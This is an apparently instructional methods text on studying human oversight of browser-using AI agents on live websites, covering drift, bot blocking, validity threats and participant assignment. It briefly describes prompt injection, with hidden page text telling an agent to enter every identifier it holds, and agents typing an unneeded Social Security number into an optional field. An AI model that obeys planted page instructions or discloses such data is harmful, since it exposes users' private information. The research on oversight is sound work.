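# Testing computer-use agents on real websites with human participants: study design, measures and validity

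## What these studies are and why they need people

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface, usually a web browser. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the screen, clicks and types until it finishes or gives up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that can do this. The agents still make mistakes, some serious, and the usual safeguard is a person who watches and can stop them. Google tells developers to supervise its tool closely on important tasks, and not to use it with sensitive data or for actions where errors can't be corrected.

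Researchers test whether such supervision works by having people supervise agents. Each participant gets a task, an agent and some means of controlling it. The researchers record what the agent did, how the participant responded, and what the participant thought of it afterwards. In a live web study, the agent acts on real, public websites that the researchers do not run. Other studies use replica sites, which researchers build to resemble real ones and whose content they keep fixed.

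Suppose a participant in a live web study asks an agent to get a quote for a personal loan. The agent opens a lender's site and starts filling in the quote form with the loan amount, purpose, name and annual income. The next field asks for a Social Security number and is marked "optional" in small grey type. The agent has the number from the participant's profile and moves the cursor to the field, although the lender would give a quote without it. The participant is half reading the agent's running commentary and has a few seconds to notice.

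Researchers deliberately build forms like this one. The test apps in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) place an optional personal field between two required ones, so that filling in everything is the easiest way to be helpful. The test forms in *GapLeak* (2026) include guidance suggesting that extra information may reduce follow-up, which makes voluntary disclosure look like part of the task. On a live site, the lender's designers may have used either design.

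One attempt at one task, by one participant with one run of the agent, is an episode.

### The agent's loop, and where a person can step in

The agent works in a loop. Software around the model sends it the participant's instruction and a screenshot of the current page. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at specific coordinates. The software carries out the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model stops proposing actions. In Google's version, the model's reply can also include a reason for the action and a safety label marking it as allowed, needing the user's approval, or blocked.

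Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the loop in the standard notation for intelligent agents. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, and the agent receives only a partial view of it, the observation *o*ₜ. Given the instruction *i*, the agent draws an action *a*ₜ from its policy π, in the simplest case like this:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

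The whole run is then a trajectory, the sequence of pairs (*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁) and so on. The "~" sign means that the agent samples its actions. This matters for study design because two participants who type the same request can get different runs, and perhaps only one of them will see the agent act on the optional box. The difference between *s*ₜ and *o*ₜ also matters, because a screenshot of the form does not show what the lender's server has already recorded.

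Some agents read the structure of the page as well as a screenshot of it. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can request a text list of the page's links, buttons and boxes, and it can set the value of a form field directly. The whole nine-digit number then appears at once, so the participant sees no typing. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets the model return several actions in one reply, such as a click, typing and a new screenshot. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. If a developer checks only once per reply, the participant may have no time between the click and the entry of the number.

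A person can enter this loop at several points. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists, among other mechanisms, a preview of the plan before the agent starts, a confirmation request before an irreversible or ambiguous step, and a control for pausing or taking over. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source interface with versions of all three and a check of the final answer. These mechanisms differ greatly in how useful they would be in the loan episode. A plan that reads "fill in the quote form" does not mention the optional box. A confirmation request just before the agent types would present the question directly to the participant. A pause button helps only someone who is already watching. A check at the end probably comes too late, because scripts on a web page can read a field before anyone presses "submit". OpenAI's *Computer use* tells developers to treat typing sensitive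 data into a form as sending it.

Designs also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In a plain "watch mode", the user follows along and can override the agent at any time, but the agent continues if the user does nothing. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent that has asked for human review stops if nobody answers within a set time. An oversight strategy is the whole way a person supervises the agent, including these defaults as well as the visible buttons.

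The agent may fill in the optional box by mistake, but the page can also lead it to do so. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads so that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. For example, an attacker might add invisible text to the lender's page instructing the agent to enter every identifier it holds. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate the user, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* because dark patterns work through visual emphasis, layout and the order of steps as well as wording. Designers first used dark patterns on people, so the same page may mislead the supervisor as well as the agent.

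### What an automatic score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic rule for scoring them. *WebPageBench* (2026) groups benchmarks for web agents by how they determine success. In some, a program compares the agent's output with a reference answer; in others, a second AI model acts as judge, or code inspects the state of the website. All three methods let researchers run hundreds of tasks without recruiting anyone, which is usually the right approach for comparing models.

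*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated shopping, video and map sites while the user's wishes change partway through. A run succeeds if the site's final state matches one of a set of acceptable states, so mistakes the agent corrects before the end don't lower its score. This rule is sensible for testing whether an agent can keep up with a changing request. In the loan example, though, an agent that typed the Social Security number and then deleted it would get the same score as one that never typed it. A cruder rule that checked only whether a quote appeared on the screen would also pass an agent that sent the number.

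Better rules would catch some of this, and automatic privacy tests do check whether an agent fills in optional fields. People can also review the runs, as they did for both outcomes and trajectories in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026). The paper recommends reporting corrected outcomes next to the original score and checking separately for real progress and for repeated actions. But nobody supervised the agent in these runs, so even a flawless account of its conduct contains no information about a supervisor.

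The research institute Data & Society (2026) names four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing its actions, controlling its behavior, and intervening in time. All four depend on the person and the interface as much as on the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, add that users have to find and define a problem before any of the controls can help, and that most benchmarks do not measure how well a system supports this. In the loan episode, the participant has to see the cursor in the box, read the grey word beside it, understand that the number is unnecessary, and find the pause button before the agent enters the number. If the participant fails at any of these steps, the agent completes the form with the unnecessary number in it.

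Some benchmarks use a simulated user, which is a cheap way to test whether an agent asks for help at reasonable moments. This is a much less convincing test of attention, because a language model playing the supervisor processes every line of commentary it receives, while a bored or hurried person may not.

Trust is harder still to score automatically. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, sort the existing measures into effectiveness, efficiency and safety. One safety measure is the "safeguard rate", which reflects how often an agent recognizes a sensitive action and asks the user to verify it. An agent that stopped at the optional box and asked for permission would do well on this measure, even if the participant clicked "yes" without reading the question. Chen and colleagues argue that features which make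 an agent's work visible, including watch modes, may lead people to assume that the system is safe and so to check it less. Trust is well founded if it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability on the task at hand. To find out whether it does, researchers have to ask people and watch what they do.

### Three outcomes and several strands

Studies of supervised agents measure three things: how often problematic actions occur, how often interventions succeed, and subjective outcomes. A problematic action is something the agent does, or fails to do, that goes against the user's interests or instructions, as judged by a rule set in advance. An intervention is a person's pause, veto, correction or takeover while the agent is working. The subjective outcomes are how demanding people found the work, how much they trusted the agent, and how much control they felt they had. Chen, Zhang and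 colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on the live web.

None of these measures is enough on its own to judge oversight. A low count of problematic actions shows that the agent seldom went wrong, but it would be just as low if the supervisor hadn't been watching. A high rate of successful intervention shows that people caught the agent's mistakes, but not whether it tried to fill in the optional box once or fifty times. And a participant can report feeling fully in control of an episode in which the agent sent the number without anyone noticing.

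Because the outcomes are so different, they need different kinds of evidence. A mixed-methods study collects both quantitative and qualitative data and combines them to answer a common question. Each kind of evidence is called a strand. For the loan episode, the log strand might show that the agent filled in the box at 14:03:22 and clicked "next" three seconds later, and that the participant did not pause it. In the ratings strand, the same participant might give the agent six out of seven for trust, and in the interview strand, explain that they saw the box but thought the lender required it. With only the log, a researcher would have blamed inattention and might have recommended a brighter highlight around the cursor. With the interview, the researcher could recommend a more suitable remedy, such as a note that the field is optional.

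Most methodologists would not call a study mixed-methods if it collects only logs and rating scales, because both are quantitative. The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues uses a typical combination of methods. The researchers checked whether each task was completed correctly, gave participants the System Usability Scale (a standard questionnaire), and interviewed them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people who supervise coding agents, adds eye tracking and bodily signals to task outcomes, interaction logs and repeated self-reports. The researchers did not want to rely on a single marker of slipping attention because people in a preliminary study had described very different signs of it.

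### Four kinds of validity

Adding more strands of evidence is not enough to make a conclusion sound. Since the late 1970s, social scientists have grouped the ways a conclusion can fail under four kinds of validity, and all four kinds of failure could occur in the loan episode. Suppose half the participants approve each action, the other half review a plan at the start, and fewer Social Security numbers are sent out in the plan-review group.

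Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that the oversight strategy caused the difference. If the lender removed the optional box in the week when most of the plan-review sessions took place, the difference may have come from that change instead. Researchers can rule this out on a site they run themselves, but on a live site they have to check for changes or spread both conditions evenly over the same days.

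Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data support the inference that the groups differ, and by how much. The agent samples its actions, so some gap between the groups would appear by chance even if the strategies were equally good. Small samples make this worse, and the usable sample is often smaller than the number of participants. If a group has 24 participants but the agent reaches for the box in only five of their episodes, the success rate of interventions in that group is based on five people, and each of them changes it by 20 percentage points.

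A study can pass both of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. Suppose researchers count presses of the pause button to find out whether participants noticed the problem. A participant who pauses because the phone rings is counted as noticing it, while one who sees the agent heading for the box but decides it doesn't matter is not. Trust ratings can mislead in the same way, since one participant may base the rating on the agent and another on the lender's well-known name.

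A study has external validity if its result also holds elsewhere, such as with another lender, a hotel booking instead of a loan, next year's model, or people who are entering their own number without a researcher beside them. This is the main advantage of testing on the live web, though it means giving up some internal validity. A replica site would keep the lender's form fixed, but whoever built it would have to guess what real lenders put on their forms.

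## Real websites as a test setting: change, blocking and personalization

In a live web study, researchers choose the task, the agent and the oversight strategy. The website's owner, such as the lender in the loan example, decides everything else and can change it at any time without telling anyone.

### Live sites and four alternatives

A saved snapshot is a copy of some web pages from one day. Every participant sees the same pages, but a button on a saved form does nothing unless someone also saved the page it leads to. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent on saved pages cannot explore and can only follow the route that the original annotator took. This is a serious problem for studies of oversight, because a participant who corrects the agent usually sends it off that route.

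A replica site is a working website whose code researchers write and whose database they fill. The agent can go anywhere the researchers have built, and they can restore the starting state after each episode. Replicas offer less variety than real websites because researchers copy a limited number of sites and only the features they noticed.

In a playback study, participants watch a recording of an agent's run and signal when they would step in. Everyone sees the same mistake at the same point, which suits questions such as whether people notice a dark pattern. But the recording doesn't respond to participants, so researchers learn when people would intervene but not whether the agent would have complied.

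The last alternative is a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which the participant believes that an AI is operating the browser, but a researcher in another room is doing it by following a script. This keeps the agent's behavior roughly constant, even on a real website, but a person imitates an agent poorly. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how seven browsing agents type, scroll and move the mouse. Several paste text or fill a whole field at once, and some move the mouse pointer in a single jump to the thing they click. A participant supervising a human typist therefore gets more warning than the real product would give.

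### Drift between sessions

Drift is change in a website, or in the agent's model, between one session and another. Older live benchmarks show how quickly it builds up. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the 2023 collection Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference routes. *WebCanvas* (2024) tracked its own live tasks for three months, during which 7 expired and the recorded route changed for 11 more.

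Newer task sets also go out of date. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions for *WebRetriever* that were meant to have stable, factual answers. In tests for *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of the reference answers no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity. Sixteen sites did not load from the testers' network.

A site's layout can change while its content stays the same, which is harder to spot because the right answer doesn't change. To isolate the effect of layout, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, built three replica sites in six designs each, modeled on different periods of the web, with the same tasks and data throughout. One small open model, working from screenshots with numbered marks on the page elements, completed 2.6% of tasks on its worst design and 21.4% on its best. When it read the page's code instead, its completion rate varied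 much less, from 20.4% to 27.8%. People completed 97.1% of tasks on every design.

The designs were decades apart and the models were weak, so one week's redesign is unlikely to cause swings that large in a current commercial agent. Still, a redesign that participants would hardly notice can change how often the agent makes mistakes, and so how often they have anything to supervise.

Whether this matters for a comparison depends on the schedule. Suppose the lender redesigns its quote form on the weekend between two weeks of testing. Before the redesign, the agent reaches for the optional Social Security box in half of all episodes. Afterwards it does so in one episode out of ten. The oversight strategy has no influence on this. Of the 24 participants who approve each action, 18 come in the first week and 6 in the second. Of the 24 who review a plan at the start, 6 come in the first week and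 18 in the second. The expected number of episodes in which the agent reaches for the box is:

- approving each action: 18 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6 of 24, or 40%
- reviewing a plan: 6 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.1 = 4.8 of 24, or 20%

Plan review seems to halve the agent's mistakes, and the redesign did all of it. In general, if *w*A and *w*B are the shares of each group's sessions that fall in the first week, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the problematic action in the two weeks, the false difference is

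(*w*A − *w*B) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

which here is (0.75 − 0.25) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2. The number of participants does not appear in the formula. A study ten times as large with the same lopsided schedule would find the same false effect and report it with more confidence. If both groups have the same share of sessions in each week, the first bracket is zero and drift only adds noise.

### How upkeep changed published scores

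Benchmark teams have met the same problem over longer periods, because they test in different months and each repairs the task list in its own way. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Two annotators checked every task. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. One team had added eight months to each date, and many others did not report how they handled the dates. The choice affects difficulty, because an agent must click through more calendar months to reach a later date.

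Teams also dropped tasks or made them easier. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues judged many of them only difficult. Browser Use's published success rate of 89% covers the remaining 588 tasks. If all 55 removed tasks count as failures, the rate is about 81%. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars.

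Akkil and colleagues then wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. Each task names the site the agent must use and has written criteria for success. A script sets the dates in tasks a fixed number of days ahead. Two reviewers judged each run and agreed in 95.9% of cases. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark.

Akkil and colleagues ran the agent again on a changed list, removing easy tasks and adding harder ones, and did not rescore OpenAI's earlier runs. The 18-point gap therefore combines the effects of harder tasks, stricter scoring and any changes to the websites or Operator between the two tests, so it doesn't show that the old score was inflated by that much. In their audit, they make a good case that WebVoyager scores from different teams are not comparable, and the same reasoning applies to their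 own comparison with OpenAI's score.

### Change during a task

A page can also change after the agent reads it but before the agent acts. For example, an airline might raise a fare while the participant is considering the agent's plan, and the agent might then book at a price the participant didn't approve.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, produced such changes on purpose in a synthetic workplace. In one task the agent books a clinic appointment. The booking site first shows the location of a session. After the agent has received that page, its next relevant request triggers a single, unannounced update of the location in the database. The old value is now wrong, although the agent can still go back and look. The researchers ran each of 16 appointments in three versions, which differed in what the agent saw at the confirmation step:

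- With nothing extra on the page, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 0 of 16.
- With a reminder to check and a link to the source, it succeeded on 2 of 16.
- With the same reminder and link plus the current location, it succeeded on 15 of 16.

Each version used the same appointments, so the researchers could compare the results in pairs. On 13 appointments the agent succeeded with the location shown and failed with only the reminder, and the reverse never happened. If the two versions were equally good, a split that one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (½)¹³, or about 0.00024. The difference remains significant (*p* = 0.003) after correction for all twelve tests in the paper.

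In a second task, on insurance claims, a policy limit changed. Opus 5 succeeded on 10 of 10 runs without help. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 1 of 10 without help and 9 of 10 when the current policy appeared again at the approval step, but this difference was not statistically significant after the same correction. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no such hint. This may explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

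The record changed in all of these versions, so the experiments do not show how much harm a mid-task change does by itself. They show that the harm depends heavily on whether the final screen displays the current value. On live sites, the owner decides what that screen displays. If one airline repeats the fare above the "pay" button and another doesn't, an oversight strategy might look good on the first airline's site because of the site's design rather than the strategy.

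Changes to a website during a task add only noise if every strategy leaves the same amount of time for them to happen. Strategies that ask for frequent approval leave more time because they make episodes longer. If a fare has a constant chance of changing and does so once an hour on average, the chance of a change is 8% during a five-minute episode and 22% during a fifteen-minute one. Episode lengths vary widely even when no person is involved. In the tests by Akkil and colleagues, Operator took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes per task. Testing the strategies on the same day doesn't remove this difference in exposure to change. Researchers shouldn't try to remove it entirely, because exposure to stale information is a real drawback of slow supervision. They should report it separately so that readers don't mistake it for worse judgment by the participants.

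### Blocking and CAPTCHAs

Many sites try to keep automated visitors out by refusing the connection, limiting the number of requests or showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Benchmark builders often avoid these sites. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several live sites, started with 139 popular candidates and kept 108 after excluding those that block automated access or require a login. Xue and colleagues also left out sites protected by CAPTCHAs. These exclusions are reasonable when the aim is to compare models, but they mean that results "on the live web" often cover only sites that allow agents and don't require an account.

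Blocking happens on the remaining sites too, and teams count it differently. Akkil and colleagues found that the makers of two agents counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, while most other teams did not say how they handled CAPTCHAs. Akkil and colleagues let a person step in only for a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs. A tester may retry after an outage or a block, but never after a mistake by the agent.

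*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's small browser agents in two passes. The first pass ran every task through Browserbase, a service that hosts browser sessions and reduces blocking. The second repeated only the tasks that a site had blocked, without Browserbase. The team also updated tasks that depended on the date, including 270 in its own benchmark, and averaged results over three runs. The protocol extends the one in *Fara-7B* (2025), which removed about 48 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, updated the dates in another 50, and allowed up to five retries when the connection dropped or a page failed to load.

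Two passes work well for software, but a participant who sat through a blocked loan application has already seen the form and perhaps the optional box. A second attempt by the same person is therefore not comparable to a first attempt, and a replacement participant costs money and arrives on another day.

Blocking can bias results as well as shrink the sample, because it is unlikely to be random and depends on what visitors do. Akkil and colleagues note that sites such as Amazon intermittently show CAPTCHAs or refuse access when behavior looks automated. Sites that limit requests respond to the number they receive. If all sessions in a laboratory share a network address, participants on Friday may see more CAPTCHAs than those on Monday. An oversight strategy that leads the agent through more pages may also cause more blocks, regardless of its place in the schedule.

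### Sites that differ by visitor, place and time

Two participants who open the same address at the same moment may get different pages. A shop can rank products by a visitor's history, and a travel site can set prices by country. Many sites also run their own experiments, in which software randomly assigns visitors to one of several designs and often stores the assignment in the browser.

Akkil and colleagues describe how websites and the correct answers to tasks can vary with the visitor's location and the time of day. The sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports depending on where the visitor is. European visitors have to deal with cookie banners that American visitors may never see. A search for locksmiths who are "open now" has a different answer at night. The researchers recommend running tests from a single country and replacing "now" with a stated time. They don't measure how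 much each difference changes an agent's results, so someone planning a study has no reliable figure to allow for.

If each participant starts with a fresh browser and the site assigns designs at random, both strategies get a mixture of designs and the comparison only becomes noisier. But if the researchers set up one laptop for each strategy and use it for all 24 participants, the lender's software may assign each laptop a design only once, so that every plan-review participant sees one form and every approval participant sees the other. The analysis would then treat a single random assignment as 24 independent ones. Clearing the browser between sessions or swapping the laptops between strategies avoids this. Neither step helps against personalization by network address, which applies to the whole laboratory.

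### Sites that recognize an agent

A site could also single out agents. Wang and colleagues tested whether this is technically possible by building a website that recorded visitors' actions. They ran each of seven agents on it about 1,000 times, on flight booking, shopping and discussion forum tasks, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse behavior distinguished the agents from people and from one another with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Technical details of the browser were less useful, with a score of 0.82, because several agents run in ordinary browsers. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught only one of the seven agents.

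*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that classified six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy when it also used details of the network connection. After three requests, the classifier already had an F1 score above 60%.

Both teams tested on websites they ran themselves, with agents they had already studied, so detection accuracy would probably be lower on a busy commercial site. They also measured only whether a site could recognize an agent, not how the site then treated it. Kang and colleagues note that some sites respond to detected bots with CAPTCHAs or misleading content. How often an ordinary shop shows an agent a different price or form is still unknown.

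If a site treated all agents alike, the effect would be the same under every oversight strategy and would mainly limit how far the findings apply to human browsing. In a study with participants, the effect can differ between strategies, because sites detect agents by their typing and mouse movement, and some strategies have the participant control the mouse. A strategy in which participants take over to fill in a field adds human typing to the session, so it might trigger fewer CAPTCHAs than one in which they only press "approve" in a separate window. That advantage would be real at the time of the study but could disappear with the next update to the detection software.

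### Keeping change out of the comparison

The main way to deal with drift is to mix the conditions in time. Researchers can alternate strategies from one session to the next, or schedule small same-day blocks of sessions in which each strategy appears equally often. If a block on Tuesday afternoon contains two sessions of each strategy, a redesign that night affects both strategies equally from Wednesday on. Researchers can then compare sessions within blocks.

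Participants who don't turn up will unbalance the blocks, and a site may change partway through a block. Blocking also can't correct for a redesign that changes which strategy works better. Plan review might do well on the old form and badly on the new one, so the average would describe neither form, and small blocks provide little evidence of such a change. Kadu and colleagues balanced the order of their versions, with five pairs of runs in each order for the insurance task, but still say they cannot rule out an effect of order.

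Saved evidence shows what the page looked like during the agent's session. Without it, a reviewer who opens the lender's form a month later cannot tell whether the Social Security number was optional when the agent acted. *WebFovea* recommends storing a time-stamped screenshot with each reference answer. Page code adds hidden text and labels that a screenshot omits. Dong and colleagues also log the requests the browser sends, because these contain search terms and filters that images don't show. In the loan example, that log would show whether the number had left the browser.

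To limit drift in *CAP*, Xu and colleagues wrote tasks with relative dates and ranges of acceptable values, kept the gap between preparing a task and testing agents on it to about a week, and had an AI judge reopen the web pages that an agent cited. They also advise reporting the test date with every score. They acknowledge that a cited page may have changed between the agent's visit and the judge's. A participant study should therefore judge each action from evidence saved during the episode, and use a second visit only to check whether the site has changed since.

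Someone also has to check the websites for changes on a schedule. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises periodic manual checks of its benchmark's 23 web addresses and 20 tasks, and an archive of each version. Periodic checks are frequent enough for a benchmark meant to last years, but a two-week laboratory study needs the same check every morning.

Control runs without a participant can catch changes that a visual check misses. The researchers run the agent alone on each task several times a day, with the same settings, and count how often it tries to use the optional box. If the count falls sharply on the second Monday, something has changed. But the agent's own randomness limits how much a few runs can reveal. If the true rate is 30% and there are five runs a day, the agent will take no problematic action on about one day in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). More runs would give a steadier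 estimate, but they also send more requests from the laboratory's address, which may trigger the bot checks researchers want to avoid.

### When to void an episode

A site will eventually go down during a session, and the researchers must decide whether to count the episode. Their decision may be biased if they already know how the episode ended. According to Akkil and colleagues, the Browser Use team manually reviewed the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but did not review the successes. Such a review can only raise the score. Researchers will introduce the same bias if they look for technical reasons to exclude failed episodes but don't check the successful ones.

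Kadu and colleagues fixed their rules before the first run of each experiment and decided whether each episode was valid before they scored it. If the model's provider rejected a request or the agent never received the promised screen, they could replace the run with one of two reserve runs per condition. If an agent used up its allowed actions, they counted the run as a failure and did not replace it. In one block, they had counted only 21 of 51 planned runs by the cutoff, so they drew no conclusion from it. Similar rules would suit studies with people, preferably applied by a reviewer who doesn't know which strategy the participant used.

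Even a strict rule can produce a false result if blocked episodes differ from the rest. Suppose researchers void every blocked episode and run 100 episodes under each of two strategies. Under both, the agent does something problematic in 30 episodes. With plan review only, the agent then carries on to the end, and sites block one episode in ten regardless of what happened in it. The other strategy adds a pause button. Participants who notice a mistake send the agent back to fix it, so these episodes involve many more pages, and sites block half of them.

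| | Plan review only | With pause button |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a problematic action | 30 | 30 |
| … of which blocked | 3 | 15 |
| Episodes without one | 70 | 70 |
| … of which blocked | 7 | 7 |
| Episodes left after voiding | 90 | 78 |
| Problematic actions among those left | 27 (30%) | 15 (19%) |

The pause button prevents none of the agent's mistakes, although it appears to prevent a third of them. The researchers applied the same rule honestly to both groups. Interleaving would not have helped either, because the strategy itself causes the extra blocking.

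The problem is easy to fix in this example because the agent made its mistakes before the block and the log contains them. Researchers should keep everything up to the moment of the block and report blocking as a separate outcome. Where they can't tell what would have happened next, they can report the rates for both extremes. If none of the voided episodes had contained a problematic action, the rates would be 27% for plan review and 15% for the pause button, and if all of them had, both rates would be 37%. These ranges overlap, so readers can't conclude much from the difference between 30% and 19%.

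Excluding blocked episodes can also change a score considerably. The agent in the *WebFovea* tests answered about 55 of 100 tasks correctly, counting its best run on each. Excluding the 16 tasks whose sites did not load raises its score to about 65%.

### The case for replicas and the case for live sites

Replica sites let people supervise the actions that matter most, which is a better argument for them than the usual one, reproducibility. On live sites, Awadallah and colleagues had to stop their data collection whenever the agent's questions led towards a real login, purchase, message or identity document. Xu and colleagues excluded tasks with real payments or private accounts. Live tests therefore tend to end just before the step where a supervisor would be most valuable. On a replica, the agent can pay the wrong person or delete the wrong file. Awadallah and colleagues compare the database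 before and after each run to see exactly which records the agent changed, then reset it. This comparison gives better evidence than any screenshot from a live site.

Replicas also take much less work to build than they used to. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 connected websites in about a month with a coding agent and six annotators, who each worked eight hours a week. The old objection that a laboratory can build only a handful of sites is now much weaker.

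The main reason to test on live sites is that nobody has a complete list of the features of real pages that mislead agents or distract the people watching them, so the builders of a replica can't know everything to include. Awadallah and colleagues had a coding agent build their replicas from recordings of people using the original applications, and reviewers then corrected faults such as dead buttons over several rounds. Such a copy is most reliable on the paths that people took, and a confused agent may take others. Results also depend heavily on the choice of site. In tests by Akkil and colleagues, Operator succeeded on every Apple task but on only 35% of those on Booking.com. A study with three replicas could get almost any result in that range, depending on which sites the builders copied. Replicas also age, because their content stays fixed while the real sites change, so even an accurate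 copy gradually becomes outdated.

Some researchers try to make replicas more like real websites. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, argue that replicas are unrealistically clean and use AI agents to add pop-up advertisements, cookie dialogs and slow loading to theirs. Of 1,260 tasks generated this way, 934 passed a test in which another agent carried out the intended solution in a real browser. This answers only part of the objection, because the added problems are ones the builders already know about.

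The opposite approach is to keep the live page but hold one part of it constant. Software in the browser rewrites the page before the agent or the participant sees it. Researchers could add the same optional Social Security field to the forms of ten real lenders, or hold a fare at one price for the whole study. The lender's name, the menus and the clutter stay real, while the feature under study is identical for everyone. However, the software has to find the right place on the page, so a redesign can leave the extra field in an odd position or remove it. An agent that reads page code may find traces of the change. The researchers also have to intercept the form before it reaches the lender, because the lender's server isn't set up to handle the extra field. The rest of the page can still change over time or vary between visitors, and the site can still block the agent.

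The better setting depends on the research question. A replica is better for testing whether one strategy stops more irreversible mistakes than another, because researchers can let the mistakes happen and present the same ones to every participant. Researchers need live sites to measure how often a supervised agent goes wrong in ordinary use, and the result will apply only to the sites that did not block the agent during the weeks of the study.

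## Comparing conditions: assigning people, tasks and agent runs

Once researchers have chosen the websites, they decide which participants use which oversight strategy and on which tasks. A careless assignment can create a false difference between strategies, as can an uneven schedule when a website changes.

### Four strategies on the live web

The study by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier, published in April 2026, compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants on the live web. They argue that researchers had mostly studied oversight features in isolation, which made whole strategies hard to compare. They describe each strategy by its delegation structure (how a person hands work to the agent) and engagement level (how involved the person stays).

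The loan example shows why delegation and engagement are separate. A participant could approve a written plan and hand over the whole job, or hand it over one step at a time. Two participants who approve a plan have delegated in the same way, but one who then answers email is much less engaged than one who watches every click.

Strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve participants' success at correcting visible problematic actions as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and trust showed the clearest context-dependent differences. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement is not enough, and that supervision must also bring critical moments to people's attention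 in time to intervene.

The contrast between occurrence and intervention is plausible, but the success rate of interventions is based only on episodes in which the agent goes wrong. Suppose 48 people each complete one episode under a strategy, and the agent goes wrong in 24 of them. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with all 48 episodes and 20 points with those 24. Even if a strategy improved both outcomes equally, the evidence would look clearer for occurrence. Comparing success rates between different sets of episodes can also introduce bias.

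It is also unclear why plans would reduce problematic actions. Participants may have corrected bad plans, or the agent may behave differently when it works from a plan. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave agents plans based on the agents' own earlier runs, with nobody supervising. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 57.6% to 61.8% for GPT-5 and fell from 67.3% to 63.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure task success, not problematic actions, but they show that a plan can change an agent's behavior, for better or worse, without human review. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a condition in which the agent writes a plan and nobody reads it.

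### One strategy each, or several in turn

With 48 participants and four strategies, researchers can assign 12 people to each strategy (a between-person design) or have everyone use all four (a within-person design). Within-person comparisons are more precise because a cautious participant is cautious under every strategy, so differences in caution largely cancel out. However, experience with one strategy can change how participants behave under the next, a problem known as carry-over.

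Carry-over is especially likely when researchers plant problems. A participant who has caught the agent typing a Social Security number into an optional box will probably watch for optional boxes afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants supervised a coding agent on six tasks in two rounds. Each round had one task without a defect, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect, in random order. Participants received feedback on their performance after each round. Because both rounds contained every defect type, the types can still be compared, but by the second round participants had good reason to be more suspicious than an ordinary user.

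Some researchers avoid learning effects by giving each person only one condition. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) did this because participants would inevitably have learned from doing the same programming task twice.

Others counterbalance, which means varying the order so that each condition comes early and late equally often. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people did the same physical task three times: unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The researchers used all six possible orders of the three conditions. Four strategies, A, B, C and D, have 24 possible orders, but four are enough. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every strategy in every position once, and each strategy directly follows each other strategy once. With 48 participants, 12 people would follow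 each order.

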